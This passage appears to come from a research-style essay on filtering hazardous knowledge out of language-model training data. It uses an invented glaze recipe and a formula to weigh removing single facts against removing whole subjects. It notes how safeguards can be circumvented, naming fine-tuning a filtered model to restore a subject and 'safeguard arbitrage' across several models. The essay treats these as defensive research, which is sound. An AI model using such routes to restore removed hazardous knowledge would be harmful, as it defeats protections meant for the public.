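Standard tests may miss some of the harm, however. Suppose a general test has 10,000 questions, 50 of them about pottery. If filtering lowers the model's accuracy on those 50 from 85% to 25%, its overall score falls by only 0.3 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for noise. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters removed a lot of text and could have changed the models in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. A benchmark of textbook questions is also unlikely to show whether a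 model has become less useful to a hospital investigating an outbreak.

Developers may not discover that a filter removed too much until the end of a long training run, and correcting it can then mean training the model again. This is a reason to test broad filters on small models first, with questions written by people who work in the neighbouring fields.

A developer can recover some of the lost benefit by offering two versions of a model. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public the filtered version and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer could make the fully capable version by training the filtered one on the missing text. Rathi and Radford expect this to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still expensive for an attacker. With SGTM, one training run could in principle produce both versions, since the developer can save a copy of the model before deleting the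 reserved parameters.

Letting users apply for the full version of a model helps a hospital that can prove who it is, but may do little for people who depend on open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that these models give poorer communities access to AI they could not afford to develop. A rural clinic that runs a downloaded model may have no practical way to apply for the full version, so a broad filter would leave it with less help.

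The developer can also remove a narrower subject. *Deep Ignorance* targeted biothreats rather than all of biology, and the guild's developer could keep text about kiln safety and mending cracked bowls. But every exception brings back some adjacent facts, and with enough exceptions the developer is choosing individual links again.

### The censor's toolkit

*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) raises a different, political objection, that the methods researchers develop to make AI safe are also good tools for censorship and manipulation. The paper discusses filtering, later training, and the checks that run while a model is in use. Filtering is the most expensive of these methods, because the censor has to control the training data and pay for the training. It also has the deepest effect, since a model can't repeat what it never learned unless somebody supplies it later.

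Ball and Hackemann's main example is China, where generative AI must conform to "socialist core values". They cite a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Chinese companies begin by filtering problematic information out of the training data and building a list of sensitive keywords. Censorship can also affect models whose developers didn't intend to censor anything. Studies have found Western models giving censored answers to questions in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to how government censorship has shaped the available text.

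Ball and Hackemann don't want researchers to stop, because they think safeguards prevent serious harm. They call for more disclosure, tests that can detect suppressed information without the developer's cooperation, and enough competing models that users can switch. They also consider the objection that the danger is exaggerated because a government can simply ban foreign models and courts in liberal democracies can restrain the misuse of AI. They answer that many countries lack such laws or the means to enforce them.

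The objection is serious, but it doesn't clearly favour removing one link over removing the whole subject. A broad filter suppresses more legitimate discussion, but a precise one may be more useful to a censor, who often wants to erase a single event without touching the rest of a country's history. Ball and Hackemann note that simple keyword and website filters are already well suited to removing specific facts and events. Users are also more likely to notice when a model lacks all knowledge of glazes than when it lacks knowledge of one additive.

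A broad filter also makes disclosure easier. The guild's developer can say publicly that it removed text about glazes, and outsiders can argue about whether it should have. If it removed only text about the additive, it can't disclose that without creating the attention hazard it wanted to avoid. The developer could let independent auditors inspect the filter in confidence, as Ball and Hackemann propose for training methods in general, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

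## Where the views disagree and what would decide between them

Each of the five views depends on a guess about how a missing link is most likely to come back. One formula puts most of these guesses on the same scale. Suppose the developer removes a link. Let a be the chance that the model infers it from the remaining text, b the chance that the user finds it elsewhere, and d the chance that a check on requests catches her when she supplies it. The link stays missing only if the model fails to infer it and the user fails to get it past the check, so the chance that it comes back is:

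r = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b(1 − d))

Nobody checks requests to an open-weight model, so d = 0 there. The formula treats the model's inference and the user's search as independent. It also applies only if the user has to tell the model the link before the model can help her use it.

With a new set of made-up values for the glaze, each criterion leads to a different link:

| Link removed | Documents | a | b | d | r, hosted | r, open-weight |
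|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mineral | 2,000 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| The purification | 6,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| The additive | 30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| The firing schedule | 400 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

The additive is the rarest link, the firing schedule is the hardest to infer, the purification is the hardest to find and the mineral is the easiest to catch. On a hosted model, the mineral is the best link to remove because, although most users can find it, the classifier catches nearly all who mention it. Without the classifier, the mineral is the worst choice and the firing schedule is the best. A developer that filters for its own service and later releases the weights would therefore have removed the wrong link.

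Even on the hosted model, removing the mineral is better than removing the firing schedule only if the classifier catches more than about 84% of the prompts that mention the mineral.

The best choice changes again with a stronger model. Suppose a rises to 0.60 for the mineral and 0.50 for both the purification and the firing schedule. Purification is now the best link to remove in both settings, but it still comes back more than half the time, with r at 0.54 hosted and 0.55 open-weight. The corresponding values of r are 0.62 and 0.92 for the mineral, and 0.68 and 0.70 for the firing schedule. The firing schedule was a good choice mainly because the model couldn't infer it, and it has lost that advantage.

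The additive does badly in the table because it is easy to infer. If a were 0.05 for the additive, r on the hosted model would be 0.38, only about five points worse than the mineral in the original table. Removing the additive would take out 30 documents instead of 2,000, and many developers would probably accept that trade. The formula doesn't include the number of documents, but rarity affects what the developer loses and how many documents the filter misses, so it can be a good reason to choose one link over another when their values of r are similar.

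### What the formula leaves out

A link with many adjacent facts is probably also easier to find, so inference and search may succeed in the same cases more often than the formula allows. With the greatest possible overlap, r would be the larger of a and b(1 − d). The ranking on the hosted model would stay the same, but with open weights the purification and the firing schedule would tie at 0.40.

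The assumption that the user has to mention the link matters more. If more than about 13% of the people who find a link can use it without telling the model, the mineral is no longer the best link to remove for the hosted model.

The formula also assumes that the model can always use a link that gets past the check. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models did slightly worse than the unfiltered one in the open-book test. They suggest that the best results may need knowledge in the model as well as text in the prompt. A model that lacks one link still has most of that knowledge, so the assumption is probably nearly right when only one link is removed.

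It is less suitable for a whole subject, where the user has to restore all four links. Multiplying the four chances, if they are independent, gives about 5% for the hosted model and 14% for open weights. Those figures are too high in one respect, because a broad filter also removes the adjacent facts the model would use to infer the links. If the model can't infer anything, the open-weight figure falls to 1.6%, which is the potter's chance of finding all four links herself. However, a single guild manual could give her all of them at once.

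She could also restore the subject by fine-tuning the model on text about glazes. *DETER* (November 2026) suggests that this takes discouragingly little text. It describes attempts to remove medical knowledge from models of up to about 1 billion parameters. After filtering, the largest model needed only 100,000 tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. That is roughly the length of a novel. Training the model to predict medical text badly, on top of filtering, raised the amount to 2.09 million tokens.

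O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were still behind after about 300 million tokens, but they had to answer biology questions, whereas *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text. A model may learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns enough facts to answer questions. Until somebody applies both measures to the same models, the amount of training needed to restore a subject will remain uncertain by a factor of thousands.

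### How well the model infers

If models are poor at inferring missing links, a developer can choose the link that is easiest to remove, which strengthens the case for removing the rarest one. If models can infer some links but not others, the developer should remove one they can't infer. If models can infer almost any link from adjacent facts, the developer has to remove those facts too, and the case for removing the whole subject becomes much stronger.

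Researchers have good evidence that models struggle to combine separately learned facts in one step, and direct evidence that writing out their reasoning helps. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes four models, including GPT-4o, that learned invented facts through fine-tuning. They recalled every fact perfectly but did no better than chance at combining two without written reasoning. They did well when they wrote out their reasoning, though they had some practice at this because the training data included examples of written two-step reasoning.

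Combining two facts is an easy case, though, when the question clearly points to both. There is much less evidence on links that require a new idea. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested whether language models about the size of GPT-2 could discover the number zero from arithmetic that didn't include it. They couldn't, whether or not they had first trained on ordinary language. But they improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples with zero, and the models with language training needed about half as many examples as those without it.

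This result is only partly reassuring for filtering. A small model may be unable to invent the missing idea, but a few dozen documents that the filter misses could teach it that idea. Current models are far larger than GPT-2, so their ability to infer a missing link is still mostly unknown. *Connecting the Dots* showed that models can recover a hidden fact from scattered hints, but not how often this would happen with a real recipe and ordinary training text.

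### What the user can get elsewhere

When b is close to 0 for every link, r is close to a, and the developer should remove the link that is hardest to infer. When b is close to 1 for every link, removing a link from an open-weight model achieves almost nothing, and a hosted developer has to rely on catching users who supply the missing link. The case for removing the link that is hardest to find is strongest between these extremes, when users can easily find some links but not others.

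Nobody has measured this difference for the links of a real chain, not even Hong and colleagues in their laboratory trial. Search agents would also quickly make any such measurement outdated.

Other models are another source. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of whether models refuse dangerous requests about biology, uses the term "safeguard arbitrage" for getting around one model's safeguards by combining several models. Its creators hope developers will adopt a common minimum standard. Such a standard would lower b for every link it covered, including links that are hard to detect in a prompt.

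### Whether anyone can check requests

This question matters only for hosted models, since d is always 0 for open weights. The case for removing the link that is easiest to catch depends on a classifier that recognises some links much better than others, so better classifiers do not always favour that link. If a classifier caught every prompt that supplied any link, d would be 1 throughout and r would equal a, and the developer should remove the link that is hardest to infer. In the glaze example, this would be the firing schedule, with r at 0.05.

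Today's classifiers probably do, but most published detection rates come from the companies that built the systems, and those rates cover broad subjects rather than single links. If a hosted service needs a classifier anyway, as Shumailov and colleagues argue, choosing a link that suits it may take little extra work.

### How many routes there are

The table covers only the case where there is a single route to the hazardous knowledge. If there were several known routes, developers would instead need to remove a set of links that together block all of them. The case for removing the whole subject would be stronger if many routes were unknown.

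The best count comes from Wang and colleagues' Harry Potter experiments, which used a map of the books to find an average of about 28 supporting paths per target fact for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Searching with the model alone found no valid path for 7 of the 100 targets on Gemma and 4 on Qwen, although the map showed paths for all of them. A developer relying on the model-only search would have thought those facts had no other support.

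These counts are probably much higher than they would be for a recipe such as a glaze, which may have only one set of ingredients that works. The researchers chose the targets with the most paths, and family relationships are unusually easy to work out in several ways. You can establish that two people are siblings through either parent or through another sibling.

For real dangerous procedures, the number of routes is probably the least certain of the five points and the hardest to study in public, because a complete list of routes would be dangerous. A developer that can't get a reliable list from specialists has a good reason to filter more broadly.

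### How much harmless knowledge the developer may lose

Experiments can measure how much a filter removes, but people have to decide how much is acceptable. A developer that can accept only a small loss will prefer to remove the rarest link or make another cut that removes little, while one that can accept a larger loss can remove the whole subject and worry less about having chosen the wrong link.

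The evidence is firmer on this point than on the others, because several teams have compared filtered and unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing about a tenth of their documents harmed the model so little, and came to think that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. Their result favours broad filters, although their tests could easily have missed losses in neighbouring specialist fields.

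*BioTIER* suggests a compromise that divides risky biology into a narrow set of topics related to catastrophes and a broader set of research with notable potential for misuse. It suggests excluding the narrow set from training data and offering the broader set to legitimate scientists through models with controlled access. The narrow set is a minute proportion of biomedical knowledge, but it still consists of topics, so it is much broader than a single link. If filtering it works, a developer could get much of the protection of a broad filter without giving up most of the subject. But the models would keep the surrounding biology, so the protection also depends on how well they can infer the missing material from it.

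### Filtering experiments on grammar

Linguists have run experiments much like the one that would settle these questions, but on grammar rather than hazardous knowledge. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) calls the method filtered corpus training. Researchers remove every sentence that contains a certain grammatical pattern, train a model on the rest, and compare it with an otherwise identical model trained on the full corpus. If both models handle the pattern equally well, the filtered one must have learned it from other sentences.

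Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from a training collection of 100 million words. These phrases are rare because English speakers usually say "five beautiful days". The researchers found 2,448 examples, in about 0.02% of the collection's utterances. They replaced the removed text with repeats of other text so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

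To get a test item right, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four corrupted versions, which would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. Models trained on all the data scored about 70%, and models that had never seen the pattern still scored 47%. Removing the rare phrases therefore reduced above-chance accuracy by only about a third.

The researchers then removed related patterns, such as "a few days is all we need", which also treats a plural as a single thing. The models became worse at predicting the missing phrase, and the loss of text alone couldn't explain the change. This is similar to removing the additive and then the survey and kiln manual that reveal it.

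In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentences that teach a model a pattern without containing it. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence affected a model's behaviour. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that didn't contain the pattern, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the model from scratch.

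For every pattern and every model, accuracy fell more than it did after removing similar random sentences. The median difference was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3 to 44. For the five patterns common enough to compare, removing 60,000 indirect sentences also did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. But many direct examples remained in that comparison, so it doesn't show that adjacent facts matter more than the link itself.

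Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test questions did less damage than removing the influential ones, so a keyword search may be a poor way to find adjacent facts. The damage was also fairly specific. Accuracy on a pattern fell by a median of 11.4 points when the researchers had targeted that pattern, but by only 0.3 when they had targeted a different one. If facts behave similarly, a developer could remove the adjacent facts for one link without losing much else.

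*Under the Influence* (2026) questions whether the earlier filtering experiments show real inference, because some evidence may have survived the filters. It cites a 2024 study by Oba and others that avoided this problem by using made-up words. Models learned from direct examples of these words but failed to generalise from indirect ones. Misra and Mahowald had tried to rule out leaks through their filter by assuming that it missed 300 phrases, and their conclusions did not change, so the disagreement remains open.

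Grammar is also easier to infer than many links. Almost every sentence gives some evidence about how English works, but most pottery books give no evidence about the temperature at which one unusual glaze melts. These experiments are good evidence that removing a rare item can fail, and they are a useful model for an experiment on recipes, but they don't measure how large *a* is for the links of a procedure.

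### An experiment with invented crafts

Researchers could settle the disagreement by training matched models on invented chains, with a different link removed from each model's data, and testing which models recover their missing link. Invented chains would make the experiment safe and rule out leaks, because the researchers would have written every document that mentions a link. For *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated web-like documents about fictional events, with questions to test what models learned from them. They also describe difficulties in making such text realistic.

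The invented facts would have to support some inferences. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses a common set of artificial biographies in which no fact follows from any other. Those biographies are good for studying recall, but they would make every link look impossible to infer. The researchers would instead write adjacent facts for some links and not for others. They would also vary how many documents mention each link, independently of how easy it is to infer. If they tested only one glaze, in which the additive is both the rarest link and the easiest to infer, they couldn't tell which property caused the result.

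One chain would also be too few to compare the links statistically. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between links that come back 33% and 45% of the time, the researchers would need about 260 chains. They could invent 300 crafts with four links each. If each craft had as many documents as the glaze, this would take about 2.5 million documents. O'Brien and colleagues filtered more than 400 million, so the invented text would still be a small part of an ordinary training set.

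Training a separate model for every removal would take far too much compute. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) explains that testing the effect of one training example takes a full pre-training run with everything else kept the same. Its experiment inserted a passage of only 194 tokens and took 32 runs, with eight random seeds for each of four versions of the data.

Many crafts can share a training run if their facts don't overlap. The researchers could divide the 300 crafts into six groups of 50. In each model, one group would keep all its text, four groups would each lose a different link, and the last would lose everything about its crafts. The groups would rotate through these treatments, so six runs would cover every treatment of every craft. All six models would start from the same parameters and read the same number of tokens. Another six runs could leave in 5% of the documents on each removed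 link, to imitate a filter that misses some.

The crafts with no text removed from the training data are an essential comparison. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without its filter, which makes it hard to judge what the filter achieved.

The researchers would then test each model in three ways:

- Alone, with plenty of time for written reasoning, to measure a.
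- With a search engine that covers a fixed set of invented pages, some easy to find and others not. Volunteers could use the same engine without a model, to measure b for people.
- With the missing link in the prompt, to check that the model can use it.

To measure d, the researchers would run a separate test in which they mix prompts that supply a link with innocent questions about the crafts and count how many of each a classifier flags. They could also test the formula by using the measured values of a and b to predict how often a user with both the model and the search engine completes a chain. If the prediction is badly wrong, inference and search are not independent.

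The results would favour different views:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Models alone restore links with adjacent facts, but not links without them | Developers should first ask how hard a link is to infer |
| When the filter misses 5%, models still learn common links but not rare ones | Rarity gives real protection against an imperfect filter |
| Models fail alone, and search restores only the links that are easy to find | Developers should remove a link that is hard to find |
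| Models use any link in the prompt, people can find most links, and the classifier catches only some | Hosted developers should remove a link that is easy to catch |
| Models often restore single links, but rarely restore a whole craft | Developers should remove the whole subject |
| Removing a link makes no difference compared with keeping all the text | Filtering one link doesn't work, at least for that kind of link |

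Several of these views could be true at once. For example, models might easily infer half the links and need a search engine for the rest. The experiment would then show how much weight to give each criterion, which would be more useful to a developer than identifying a single best criterion.

In an experiment with invented crafts, researchers could give some crafts a second route that the narrow filter ignores, and see how much better the broad filter does. This would not show how many routes a real procedure has, because the researchers would choose the number themselves. They could measure lost knowledge by asking harmless questions about each craft, such as how to mend its tools, but measuring the loss would not settle how much is acceptable.

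The main practical difficulty is model size. Dai and colleagues could retrain so often because their models had about 67 million parameters, and models that small can't reason well enough in writing for a realistic test. Continuing the pre-training of a capable open-weight model on the invented crafts would take less compute than training a large model from scratch. The model could already reason, and its earlier training data would have contained nothing about the crafts. But it might store facts learned this late differently from facts learned throughout training, so the researchers would still need to train at least one large model from scratch as a check.

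The researchers should repeat the experiment with models of at least three sizes. If the same links stay hardest to restore as models grow, a developer could choose a link using a small model and keep that choice for a large one. If the order changes, the developer would have to choose again for every new model.
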